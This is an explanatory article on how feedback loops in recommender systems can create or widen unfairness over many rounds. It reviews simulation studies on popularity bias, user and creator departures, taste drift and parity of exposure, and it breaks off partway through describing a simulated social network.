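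Even researchers with access to a platform can rarely run long tests on it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that A/B tests often last only a few weeks, which makes long-term effects hard to predict. In a short test, it is also hard to separate the effect of the recommender from the effect of outside events. Klimashevskaia and colleagues, for example, describe a two-week study of popularity bias on an Austrian newspaper's website, during which two major public events took place.

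## Why can unfairness appear only after many rounds?

A recommendation can change what the system learns, who stays on the platform and what people like, and each of these changes affects later lists. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such feedback loops into five types, according to the part of the system that a decision changes. They checked these types against 24 papers on automated decisions in areas such as lending, policing and college admissions. In a recommender the five loops look like this:

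| Loop | What a recommendation changes | How unfairness can build up |
|---|---|---|
| Model loop | Which responses reach the training data | Neglected items stay unknown |
| Outcome loop | Whether the user clicks | The system mistakes its own influence for interest |
| Feature loop | Recorded traits, such as an item's click count | Small leads grow, equal exposure brings unequal clicks, and items change groups |
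| Sampling loop | Who is on the platform | Badly served people leave |
| Individual loop | What people like | Tastes move towards what the system shows |

Pagan and colleagues write mostly about people whose traits a system measures, but the feature loop also applies to items. An item's click count plays much the same role as a borrower's credit score. Several loops can run at once.

### Neglected items stay unknown

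The model loop exists because a recommender gets responses only to the items it shows. Suppose every new song on a music service would appeal to 10 percent of listeners, and the system tries each song on a test audience and drops it if nobody clicks. If songs by independent artists are shown to 20 listeners and major-label songs to 50, the system drops about 12 percent (0.9²⁰) of the independent songs and 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰) of the major-label songs, although all the songs are equally good. The system collects no more data on the dropped songs, so retraining cannot correct the mistake.

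A static test would probably not reveal this. Its hidden clicks come from the same log as its training data, and nobody in the log clicked on the dropped songs, so leaving them out does not lower measured accuracy. Measures such as PopREO ignore items with no recorded likes, so they would not detect the loss either. Parity of exposure would at least show that independent songs get less attention, but not that listeners would have wanted more of them. Stoecker and colleagues point out that the loop distorts the test data as well as the training data. Replay would miss the loop too, since its training data do not depend on what the tested model recommends.

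Pagan and colleagues demonstrated the loop in a simulation with 1,000 users, split into two equal groups, and a single item, such as a video. The system predicted each user's interest from past clicks and recommended the video if the prediction was above 50 percent. At first the training data were so noisy that the predictions were uninformative. The system then learned only from users who got the recommendation. Its errors soon disappeared for group 1, whose members were more interested on average, but lasted much longer for group 2. They eventually disappeared there too, because random variation put a few members of group 2 above the threshold and the system learned from them.

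For some providers, a fair share of attention would come too late if it took many rounds to arrive. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking* that news stories and job applications are relevant only for a short time. A news story gains very little if it gets its fair share of attention a week later.

### Small leads grow

Early clicks raise an item's estimated relevance, which gives it a better position and more clicks. Patro and colleagues add that some users choose an item because they see that others have chosen it. Whether an early lead grows depends on how strongly exposure responds to popularity.

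Take two groups of items, A and B, with *a* and *b* past clicks. Each round adds 1,000 clicks, which the groups share in proportion to their exposure. Group A's share of exposure is

$$e_A = \frac{a^q}{a^q + b^q}$$

In system P, *q* is 1, so exposure is proportional to past clicks. In system S, *q* is 2, so exposure is proportional to squared clicks. A third system, R, uses the square root, which means that *q* is 0.5. The table gives group A's share of exposure if the clicks always split exactly as expected:

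| System | Clicks at the start (A to B) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600 to 400 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| S | 550 to 450 | 60% | 65% | 69% | 88% |
| R | 692 to 308 | 60% | 57% | 56% | 53% |

In the first round of system S, group A has 55 percent of the past clicks but gets 59.9 percent of the exposure. It therefore gets 599 of the 1,000 new clicks, which raises its share of all clicks to 57.5 percent. Squaring the click shares then gives group A 64.6 percent of the exposure in round 2. In system P, each group's share of exposure equals its share of past clicks, so the new clicks don't change the shares.

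A static test that compares the two groups' exposure would give all three systems the same score. A test for popularity bias could distinguish them, because it compares exposure with past clicks. Group A gets more exposure than its clicks warrant in system S and less in system R. Even a single measurement can therefore give some warning, provided that future clicks follow exposure.

Real clicks would also vary by chance. In system P, group A's share would drift a little in the early rounds and then settle, typically within one or two percentage points of 60%. Chance matters much more for new items than for established ones. If the groups started with 6 and 4 clicks and gained only 10 per round, the typical deviation would be about 12 percentage points.

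*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives the general theory for two items that gain one click at a time. When *q* is below 1, the items' shares of clicks even out. When *q* is 1 and the items are equally appealing, each run settles at its own random share. When *q* is above 1, one item eventually gets all further clicks. Franchini derives the rule by reducing a published recommendation model to one user and two items. The full model also uses similarities between users, and no such simple rule describes it.

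A recommendation list has only a few places, so a small difference in score can decide whether an item appears at all. This can have an effect like squaring click counts, which no operator would do on purpose. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that it happens even if the scores are perfectly accurate. One example is Singh and Joachims's job applicants, whose relevance differed by 0.03 between the groups.

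The example also assumes that people click on whatever they see. To the extent that they do, recommendations create an outcome loop, in which the system counts clicks it caused as evidence of interest. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20 percent, and not recommending it lowered the chance by the same amount. The system started without bias, but after about 10,000 steps it overestimated group 1's interest by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and underestimated group 2's by the same amount. It still predicted clicks well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little wrong.

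### Equal exposure brings unequal clicks

Suppose an operator enforces parity of exposure by giving each of two groups of artists 1,000 views per round. If listeners click on 6 percent of the songs they see from group A and 4 percent of those from group B, group A gains 60 clicks per round and group B gains 40. After ten rounds, group A is 200 clicks ahead, although every round passed the parity test. The difference in clicks has grown tenfold since the first round, but group A's share of all clicks has stayed at 60 percent, so whether the gap is growing depends on how it is measured.

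Users may respond less to one group's items because they like them less or because they are prejudiced against the group. An employer who discriminates against a group will pass over its candidates even when they are at the top of the list. Patro and colleagues cite a user survey in which the effect of fair exposure depended heavily on the job description and the candidates' profiles. Differences in activity can also lead to unequal outcomes. On a social network, a group whose members respond to more suggestions will form more connections. Akpinar and colleagues study this process with a model of a growing network.

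De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish equality of exposure from equality of impact, which requires groups to receive equal engagement. In the example, equal impact would mean giving group B 60 percent of the exposure. That seems reasonable if prejudice explains group B's low response, but much less so if listeners prefer the other group's songs.

Unequal clicks can also bring back unequal exposure. Most platforms have more than one list that directs attention, and Patro and colleagues mention trending lists, advertisements and suggestions of similar items. If the operator corrects only the main list, group A's extra clicks can still raise its exposure in the others. A static test of the main list would show perfect parity. According to Patro and colleagues, most research on fair ranking looks at a single ranking or adds up several independent ones.

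### People leave, and their data go with them

Users who get poor recommendations may stop using the service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the consequences for any system that retrains on its users' data. Let *n*ₜ be the number of users in a group in round *t*, *R*ₜ the system's error rate for them, ν(*R*ₜ) the share who stay, and *b* the number of newcomers per round. Then

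$$n_{t+1} = \nu(R_t)\, n_t + b$$

If the error rate *R* stays constant and that fraction of users leaves each round, so that ν(*R*) = 1 − *R*, the group settles at *b*/*R* users. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and the error rate is 5 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. The first group ends up with 20,000 users, while the second ends up with 5,000 and supplies a fifth of the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all users, so the next model will tend to favour the larger group, and the difference in error rates can widen.

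Unfairness can emerge even if the groups start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 had similarly high accuracy under a single decision rule, so the system would have passed a static fairness test at the start. Chance then left one group with slightly fewer users, the next rule fitted the other group slightly better, and the difference kept growing. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group. In repeated runs, the minority usually lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

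A simpler case shows why equality is fragile. Suppose a news site must choose one mix of politics and sport for everybody, on a scale from −1 to 1. Half the readers want −1 and half want 1. Training picks the average, 0, which serves both halves equally badly. If the readers who want −1 reach 51 percent, the average moves slightly towards them, which makes them a little happier than the others, so more of them stay. With the loss and retention formulas that Hashimoto and colleagues use for this case, their share is 51.1 percent one round later, and it keeps rising until the site serves only them. In general, equality is unstable if serving one group better makes the service enough worse for the other and users react strongly enough to errors. A personalised recommender can weaken the effect by giving each half a different mix, but users still share much of the model, such as the numbers that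 describe the items.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system on 1,000 online workers. The workers retyped tweets in African American or standard American English, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. Compared with ordinary training, a method that puts extra weight on the worst-served cases raised median satisfaction for African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and raised the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. If those shares held, the equation above implies that the group would eventually be twice as large as under ordinary training. However, the researchers simulated the change over time from the survey answers, and they assigned tweets to workers regardless of the workers' own dialect.

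Pagan and colleagues' sampling loop shows how departures can make unfairness harder to detect later. In their simulation, users who did not get the recommendation left, and larger groups attracted more newcomers. Group 2, which was less interested in the video, shrank from 504 to 89 of the 1,000 users within 10,000 steps. A static test at the beginning would have shown that group 2 got fewer recommendations. By the end, most remaining users were interested in the video and received it, so the same test would have found a much smaller problem. De Pasquale and colleagues found a similar drift when the groups' chances of getting a recommendation were 50 and 40 percent. Both results depend on the assumption that newcomers resemble current users.

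Providers can leave as well. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, three groups of users value three creators as follows:

| User group | Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the system gives each user one recommendation, the best match, each group receives content worth 0.9, so a static test of user fairness would show no gap. But creator 2 gets only 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8 percent of the exposure. Creators in this model tend to leave if they get less than 10 percent, and the chance that creator 2 stays is below 1 percent. Once creator 2 leaves, the best remaining content for group 3 is worth 0.2. The gap between user groups rises from 0 to 0.7, although users' tastes haven't changed and the system still recommends the best available match to everyone.

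Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum exposure would keep creator 2, but it would also force the system to recommend creator 3, whom hardly anybody wants. A minimum that depends on how much users value each creator avoids this problem, but it could eliminate a rare viewpoint that only creator 3 represents.

Several models make similar assumptions. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, a 2024 overview, describes models in which creators leave if their exposure or engagement stays too low. In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) let both users and creators leave for good. They proved that a system that always gives users their favourite creators can get arbitrarily little engagement compared with one that plans for departures. However, when both sides can leave, even finding a plan guaranteed to come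 within a fixed factor of the best one is computationally intractable in general.

A recommender system can become unfair to some providers even when it takes providers' interests into account. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated two groups of providers that differed only in how quickly recommendations increased their satisfaction. A system that maximised providers' satisfaction favoured the group that responded faster, and fewer providers remained viable. An average over all providers would have hidden this damage.

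These results depend on the rule for leaving, which the researchers chose. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite evidence from the streaming platform Twitch that when a star leaves, viewing and production fall in the star's categories, and smaller creators with similar content put in less effort. This suggests that departures can spread, but does not show that low exposure causes the first departure.

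### Tastes move towards what the system shows

In the individual loop, recommendations change the user, whose tastes may shift. Yet Gohar and colleagues found less research on long-term fairness for users than for items.

De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple model. Let *x*ₜ be a user's interest in a topic, between 0 and 1, and let *r*ₜ be 1 if the system shows the topic and 0 if it does not. Each round moves the user's interest a fraction α of the way towards what the system showed:

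$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

The system shows the topic only to users whose interest is above 0.5. Suppose one group starts between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4. With α = 0.1, the averages after ten rounds are 0.86 and 0.14. The difference has grown from 0.2 to 0.72, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

Every recommendation in this process matches the user's current interest, so an accuracy test would not detect a problem in any round. Pagan and colleagues classify the result as historical bias, in which the data describe people correctly but earlier decisions helped make them unequal. Not every difference in taste is unfair. A difference in interest in cooking may not matter, but if the topic is engineering jobs and the groups are women and men, a small initial difference could become a large difference in opportunity.

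Providers can lose out in the same way. If listeners grow to like what they hear, demand for rarely played artists falls. These artists' low exposure would then count as fair under a measure that compares exposure with users' current tastes.

The direction of the shift depends on the model. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) studies a model in which a user's average opinion can become either more or less extreme than the user's original leaning. De Pasquale and colleagues found that occasional random recommendations kept opinions away from the extremes but reduced engagement. They acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it offends them, which their model leaves out.

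### Items change groups

When items are grouped by popularity, recommendations can move an item from one group to another. This is a feature loop in which the changing feature is the group label.

*Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* gives an example with two popular items, A and B, and two unpopular ones, C and D. The system shows two items at a time, and a fairness rule requires one from each pair. If D attracts more clicks than C, the system keeps choosing D. The unpopular pair still gets half the places, but C gets none. Eventually D may become more popular than A or B and still occupy the place meant for unpopular items.

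A static test would show parity at the start, and a dynamic test would show it in every round if the groups kept their original members. Updating the groups, as the paper's method does, would move D into the popular pair and give C a new chance at the reserved place, though an item that had dropped out of the popular pair might be chosen instead. Part of the problem is that parity between groups doesn't protect individual items. Whether C is treated unfairly depends on whether people would like it if they saw it.

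*A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (2023) also describes a case where outdated labels have the opposite effect: an item that is no longer popular still receives the exposure that an earlier fairness requirement assigned to it.

### Loops that leave a gap alone or close it

None of these loops has to make unfairness worse. System P leaves the gap unchanged, and system R shrinks it. In Pagan and colleagues' feature loop, two groups were equally interested in the video, but the recorded data initially understated group 2's interest by 0.2. As the system collected new and more accurate observations, this error fell to about zero over 50,000 steps. A static test at the start would have made the system look more biased than it later became.

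Control theorists call a feedback loop positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it dampens one. These labels are not enough to predict a system's long-term behavior, because the same system can do either depending on its operating conditions, and a loop that amplifies at first may level off. Pagan and colleagues therefore ask where a system ends up. A researcher who claims that a recommender amplifies unfairness has to show that the gap grows in that particular system, not just that the system has a feedback loop.

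Chance makes it harder to tell whether a gap will last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of college admissions in which two groups are identical, the college treats them equally, and attending it improves the next generation's prospects. Gaps still appeared at random, especially in small populations. They faded and reappeared, and the more college mattered for success, the longer they took to fade. When whichever group was ahead received a slight advantage, the gaps became permanent. Recommenders differ from colleges in many ways, but a gap that grows over a few rounds could likewise be a passing fluctuation or the start of a lasting lead, and a single run may not be enough to tell which.

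## What happens over time when nothing is done about fairness?

In most simulations, an ordinary recommender gradually concentrates attention on items that were already popular, but some algorithms do the opposite. The effects on groups of people depend on the data and the measure. All six experiments here are closed-loop simulations of uncorrected recommenders. Holzleitner and colleagues use the same kind of loop to test corrections. Three of the six experiments measure only how concentrated or diverse people's choices become, which does not by itself measure unfairness.

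### Similar accuracy, different popularity bias

Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015), in *What recommenders recommend*, compared 13 algorithms on about 404,000 MovieLens ratings, which 4,896 users had given to 963 films. Each algorithm recommended ten films to every user. Five of them show how much the results differed:

| Algorithm | Prediction error (stars) | Different films recommended | Average ratings per recommended film | Concentration over 50 rounds |
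|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funk-SVD | 0.81 | 425 | 595 | Rose slightly |
| Factorization machines | 0.81 | 286 | 813 | Rose slightly |
| User-based neighbours | 0.86 | 268 | 394 | Fell, then rose slightly |
| Koren-MF | 0.86 | 37 | 357 | Rose slightly |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | – | 865 | 854 | Rose strongly |

Funk-SVD, factorization machines and Koren-MF are related to matrix factorisation. The neighbour method recommends films that people with similar ratings liked. Bayesian Personalized Ranking only ranks films, so it has no prediction error. Funk-SVD and factorization machines were almost equally accurate, but factorization machines recommended films with over a third more ratings on average. Koren-MF was about as accurate as the neighbour method and recommended the same 37 films to nearly everyone.

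The last column comes from a simulation. In each round, every user picked one of their ten recommended films at random and rated it, and the new ratings were added to the data. Each rating was drawn at random from the overall distribution of ratings, so it did not depend on whether the user would like the film. Jannach and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the ratings were as the rounds went on.

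A static check of variety would have favoured Bayesian Personalized Ranking. It recommended 90 percent of the films to at least one user and spread its recommendations more evenly than almost any other algorithm. But it recommended popular films far more often than unpopular ones, so their lead in ratings kept growing. The neighbour method recommended fewer films, but these had slightly fewer ratings on average than the catalogue as a whole (394 against 420), and the distribution of ratings became more even for about 30 rounds. A low average is not enough by itself, because Koren-MF also favoured films with few ratings, but its recommendations brought new ratings to so few of them that concentration rose.

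The results also depended on the data. Funk-SVD reduced concentration on a sparser set of film ratings from Yahoo, where the Gini index started at 0.66 instead of 0.49. Jannach and colleagues warn that the simulation exaggerates all these effects because every new rating goes to a recommended film. They were more interested in whether algorithms differ than in the exact size of the difference. The simulation covers only films and does not compare groups of users or providers, so it does not measure unfairness to people.

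### Whose tastes come to dominate the data?

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) added a comparison between men and women. It used a larger MovieLens set, with about a million ratings of 3,706 films from 4,331 men, who supplied 75 percent of the ratings, and 1,709 women. The simulation ran for 20 rounds with three algorithms: Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a user-based neighbour method, and a list of the most popular films the user had not yet rated. The probability that a user picked a film fell exponentially with its rank in the list.

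Under all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular and fewer different films appeared in the lists. Bayesian Personalized Ranking again had the strongest effect. Mansoury and colleagues explain the rise with a short derivation. Let *P*ₜ be the average popularity in the data, |*D*ₜ| the number of ratings, *K* the number of new ratings per round, and θₜ the amount by which recommended films are more popular than the films in the data. Then

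$$P_{t+1} \approx P_t + \frac{K\,\theta_t}{|D_t| + K}$$

If the dataset has a million ratings, each round adds 6,040 new ones, and the recommended films have 500 more ratings than average, the average rises by about 3 per round. The derivation assumes that θₜ is positive. If it is negative, the same equation predicts a fall. In the 2015 experiment, the neighbour method initially recommended films less popular than average. The equation shows how a bias in the lists enters the data, but whether the lists are biased depends on the algorithm and the dataset.

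To follow users' recorded tastes, Mansoury and colleagues computed the share of each film genre in a user's history and compared it with the shares at the start. If *p* stands for the original shares and *q* for the current ones, the usual form of their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{g} p_g \log \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a user moves from 60 percent drama and 40 percent action to an even split, it is 0.02 with natural logarithms. If the shares swap, the shift doubles and the divergence quadruples to 0.08.

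Women's recorded tastes drifted further from their starting point than men's under all three algorithms. The genre profiles of the two groups also became much more alike. Women's profiles moved towards the original average of all users, while men's moved slightly away from it. Mansoury and colleagues think this happened because men's ratings dominated the data, so the system tended to recommend films that men had rated.

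Some of the difference may simply reflect the women's shorter rating histories, which averaged 144 films against the men's 174. If every user adds 20 films, the new films make up 12 percent of the average woman's history and 10 percent of the average man's. Because the measure grows roughly with the square of the shift, this alone would make women's drift about 40 percent larger, even if the recommendations suited both groups equally well. Comparing men and women with equally long histories would separate the two explanations.

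This experiment measures an effect on the records of a group of people. The simulated users choose by rank and have no tastes, so the experiment can't show whether women ended up with recommendations they liked less. Mansoury (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, concedes that a real user may prefer something further down the list. The concern that women could be worse off is still reasonable, since a system that learns from a distorted record may no longer reflect what a user originally wanted.

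### Four measures for men and women

Braun, Bhaumik and Dey (2024), in *Metrics for Popularity Bias in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, proposed four measures for following popularity bias in different user groups. They tested them with 1,000 MovieLens users and 1,000 users of Yelp, a site for reviewing restaurants and other businesses. They ran four algorithms for 40 rounds: two kinds of matrix factorisation (SVD and NMF), a user-based neighbour method, and an item-based one, which recommends items similar to those the user already chose. The MovieLens results depended on the measure:

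| Measure | What it captures | Result on MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group Gini | How concentrated each group's choices are | The gap between men and women narrowed, except under the item-based method, where it widened |
| Dynamic ΔGAP | How much more popular a group's recommendations are than its past choices | Small differences between men and women |
| Between-group GAP | How far the two groups differ in this respect | Rose, reaching about 0.1 under NMF and the user-based method |
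| Cosine similarity | Whether both groups get the same items equally often | Close to 1 and stable, except under the item-based method, where it fell |

Under the user-based method, men and women became more alike by one measure but less alike by another. Under the item-based method, men and women got much more similar recommendations in the first round than later, a change that a static test can miss. On Yelp, the between-group GAP stayed low for all four algorithms.

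The between-group GAP needs some care. Define an item's popularity as the share of users who have interacted with it. For each group, average the popularity of the items in its members' histories (*H*) and in their recommendation lists (*L*). The measure compares the groups' ratios of "unpopularity":

$$\Delta = \frac{1-L}{1-H}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{men}} - \Delta_{\text{women}}|}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{men}} + \Delta_{\text{women}})}$$

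The same gap can describe a small or a large difference in popularity. Suppose the men's and women's histories both average 0.40. If the men's lists also average 0.40 and the women's average 0.46, the ratios are 1 and 0.9, and the gap is about 0.1. The women's recommendations are 15 percent more popular than their past choices. If both histories average 0.10 instead, the women's lists have to average 0.19 to produce the same gap, which makes them nearly twice as popular as the women's past choices.

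Braun and colleagues interpret the value of 0.1 to mean that one group got well-matched recommendations and the other got items about 14 percent too popular. This interpretation does not fit their other results. Under NMF and the user-based method, both men and women eventually got films less popular than their past choices, because the system had run out of popular films they had not seen. The gap probably means that one group's recommendations fell further below the popularity of its past choices, and it is unclear whether that group was worse off.

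The choice model makes this outcome almost inevitable. Each user accepts all ten recommendations in every round, and the system records its own predicted ratings as true. After 40 rounds, each user has 400 simulated ratings on top of an average of 162 real ones on MovieLens and 75 on Yelp, so the later rounds mostly show the effect of training a model on its own predictions.

These measures compare groups of people, so they are more relevant to fairness than a single Gini index for the whole system, but they don't measure how well the recommendations serve anyone. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that men and women may want different things, so a fall in cosine similarity is not necessarily a fault.

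### Local artists lose ground

*Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) focuses on providers in a simulation of music recommendation. The simulation uses 2018 and 2019 listening histories from Last.fm, a music site, covering 11,776 users and about 100,000 tracks labelled by the artist's country. In each of 100 rounds, the system recommends ten new tracks to each user, who listens to one. The choice is close to random, with a 15 percent chance for the top track and 6 percent for the last.

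Music from the listener's own country made up 18 percent of the average history at the start. After 100 rounds, the recommendations differed from the original histories as follows:

| Algorithm | Share of local music | Share of American music |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | −6.6% | +3.5% |
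| LightGCN | −3.5% (not significant) | +0.5% (not significant) |
| Item-based neighbours | +0.4% (not significant) | +4.8% |

These are relative changes, so under NeuMF the local share fell from 18 to about 11 percent. NeuMF, MultiVAE and LightGCN use neural networks or related methods. NeuMF extends matrix factorisation, MultiVAE compresses a user's history and reconstructs it, and LightGCN passes information between connected users and items.

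Every algorithm except LightGCN started with a local share that differed from the share in users' histories. The difference kept growing under NeuMF and MultiVAE, while under Bayesian Personalized Ranking and the item-based method the local share drifted back towards its original level. A static test in the first round would therefore have understated the long-run problem for NeuMF and MultiVAE and overstated it for the other two.

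Averages also hid changes for individual listeners. The item-based method kept the average local share almost constant, yet it changed the mix of countries in users' histories more than any other personalised algorithm did. Opposite changes cancel out in an average. If one Finnish listener's share of Finnish music falls from 30 to 10 percent and another's rises from 10 to 30, the average stays at 20. The same method stayed closest to users' original mix of popular and unpopular tracks, so it would have looked like the safest choice in a check for popularity bias alone.

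Listeners in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy saw the largest changes under most algorithms. A small catalogue does not fully explain this, since Norway, Australia and the Netherlands also had few tracks and were among the least affected. According to Lesota and colleagues, people in those three countries already listened to more American and less domestic music than average. In many countries, the share of local music fell without a significant rise in American music's share, which suggests that music from elsewhere replaced the local tracks.

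This experiment comes closest of the six to measuring unfairness to people, because it shows which artists lose exposure and which listeners are affected. It assumes that the original share of local music was right. That seems a sensible starting point, though some listeners may be happy to discover foreign music. The country label is only a rough guide to culture, since a Finnish artist may sing in English.

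### Do recommendations make purchases broader or narrower?

Two recent simulations by largely the same researchers seem to give conflicting results on individual diversity. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that individual purchases became more diverse, while total demand concentrated on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (February 2026) reported that individual diversity falls over time.

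The 2025 simulation used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and treated 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, as items. It compared seven algorithms, including Bayesian Personalized Ranking, NeuMF and LightGCN, over 24 monthly rounds. Each simulated customer bought as many items per day as the real customer had. Customers followed recommendations at an adoption rate that varied between runs from 0 to 100 percent, favouring items with high scores. Otherwise, they chose from a set of generally popular items (40 percent), their own past favourites (40 percent) and unfamiliar items (20 percent). Barlacchi and colleagues ran each combination of algorithm and adoption rate three times.

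They measured individual diversity with a Gini index of how often each customer bought each item. By the end of the simulation, this index was lower at higher adoption rates, with a total reduction of 11 percent (LightGCN) to 35 percent (NeuMF). The effect came mainly from medium and heavy buyers. The index hardly changed for the tenth of customers who bought least, perhaps because the system had too little data on them. The effect therefore differs between groups of people, but the groups are defined by how much people buy, and it is not clear that unchanged diversity harms anyone.

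The market as a whole became more concentrated under most algorithms. Under LightGCN, collective diversity fell by as much as 28 percent between no adoption and full adoption. Its lists contained only the 20 most popular items, and at full adoption all other items stopped selling. The average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. Under NeuMF, concentration was about the same at full adoption as at zero, and customers' purchases overlapped less. NeuMF helped niche items sell more, but mostly to people who had already bought them.

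"More diverse" overstates the individual result, because the index covers only items the customer has bought. It measures how evenly purchases are spread over those items, and is a poor measure of how many there are. Someone who buys coffee and tea ten times each has an index of 0, meaning perfectly even. If the same person then buys eight new products once each, the index rises to 0.51, although most people would call their purchases more varied than before.

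The 2026 simulation kept the same basic design and index, with eight algorithms and five runs per setting. The data came from 1,021 Amazon customers with 1,448 items and 366 Last.fm listeners with 9,254 artists. At any fixed adoption rate, the individual Gini index rose month after month, meaning each person's choices became less even.

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose the index took these values:

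| Share of choices from recommendations | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 percent | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The 2025 study compares the two groups in month 24, when people who follow recommendations have more even purchases than people who don't (0.60 against 0.70, where lower is more even). The 2026 headline comes from comparing each group with itself in month 1, which shows that both groups' purchases have become less even. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* calls the month-24 comparison "static", even though it follows 24 rounds of simulation, and describes the apparent gain in diversity as illusory.

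That judgement goes too far, because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where no one followed any recommendations. We therefore cannot infer the recommender's effect from the decline alone. Isolating that effect requires comparing runs with and without the recommender in the same month. In the invented table, the recommender spreads purchases more evenly in both months.

The choice model is one of at least two other possible causes of the decline. People who ignore recommendations often return to past favourites, and a person becomes more likely to choose popular items as their purchases become less even. People's choices in the simulation can therefore narrow even without the recommender's influence. This explanation does not apply at full adoption, because all choices then come from the recommendation lists.

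The other is the measure itself, which appears to use each person's accumulated history. For example, someone might always make half of their purchases from one category and a tenth from each of five others. After four purchases, they might have bought coffee twice and tea and soap once each, which gives a Gini index of 0.17. After 100 purchases in the expected proportions, the index doubles to 0.33, although the person's tastes haven't changed. Computing the index separately for each month would make it easier to tell whether behaviour had changed.

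The evidence on total demand is easier to interpret because the runs with and without recommendations differ clearly. On Amazon, the SpectralCF algorithm raised the collective Gini index from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Under the same algorithm, coffee sold 36 percent more at 80 percent adoption than at 20 percent, while some other items in the example lost most of their sales. On Last.fm, the effect was small and irregular. The most popular music got its extra plays from existing listeners and gained almost no new ones.

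Neither study measures unfairness to people. In the Amazon examples, the items are kinds of product, so more concentration could mean that many coffee sellers gain or that only one does. The Last.fm data identify artists, but the simulation does not group them or test whether listeners would have liked the artists who lost out.

### The same algorithm can have opposite effects

It would be useful to know which algorithms are safe to run without a correction, but the simulations disagree about several of them:

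| Algorithm | Strong concentration or loss of exposure | Little change, or the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | Jannach and colleagues; Mansoury and colleagues; *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Amazon) | Lesota and colleagues |
| User-based neighbours | Mansoury and colleagues | Jannach and colleagues |
| NeuMF | Lesota and colleagues | Barlacchi and colleagues |
| LightGCN | Barlacchi and colleagues | Lesota and colleagues |

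Only Bayesian Personalized Ranking gives fairly consistent results across the music and retail simulations, while NeuMF and LightGCN swap ranks. This is partly because the studies measure different things, since a system can concentrate demand without favouring any country. The rules for simulated users also differ. Retail customers can buy the same item repeatedly, so LightGCN can keep recommending the same 20 items. Music listeners never get the same track twice, so every algorithm has to recommend other tracks.

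Tuning probably matters too. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven algorithms when Barlacchi and colleagues tuned each one, but the least accurate personalised algorithm when Lesota and colleagues used default settings. Jannach and colleagues had already shown that settings alone can change the bias. In their experiments, Funk-SVD predicted ratings best after 50 to 60 training steps, when its recommendations were also highly concentrated. Further training made the predictions slightly worse but spread the recommendations over more films. An operator who tunes only for accuracy may therefore choose a more concentrated version of the same algorithm without noticing.

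## How can equal exposure still leave a growing gap?

Parity of exposure controls how often a system shows each group, but not who looks at the lists or how they respond. Akpinar and colleagues studied this in a simulated social network that recommends new contacts, much like LinkedIn's "People You May Know". Their correction met the parity requirement almost exactly, yet the majority group's lead in connections kept growing.

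### The simulated network

The network has 1,000 members, 65 percent in a majority group and 35 percent in a minority, for example men and women. Nobody joins or leaves. The starting links are random but favour the majority, whose members have about 34 connections on average, 30 percent more than the minority's 26. Links within a group are also somewhat more common than expected by chance.

A run lasts 2,500 steps. Members ask for recommendations after random waiting times, and members with more connections wait less. For someone with *n* connections, the average wait in steps is

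$$\frac{1}{0.001 + 0.00002\,n}$$

This gives a wait of 595 steps for a member with 34 connections and 658 steps for one with 26, so the average majority member starts out asking for lists about 10 percent more often. At these rates, a member sees only about four lists in the whole run, although the waits get shorter as networks grow.

When a member asks for a list, the system estimates the probability *p* of a connection with each possible contact:

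$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 50 \cdot \text{viewer's network size} + 50 \cdot \text{shared contacts} - 5 \cdot \text{distance} + \text{noise}$$

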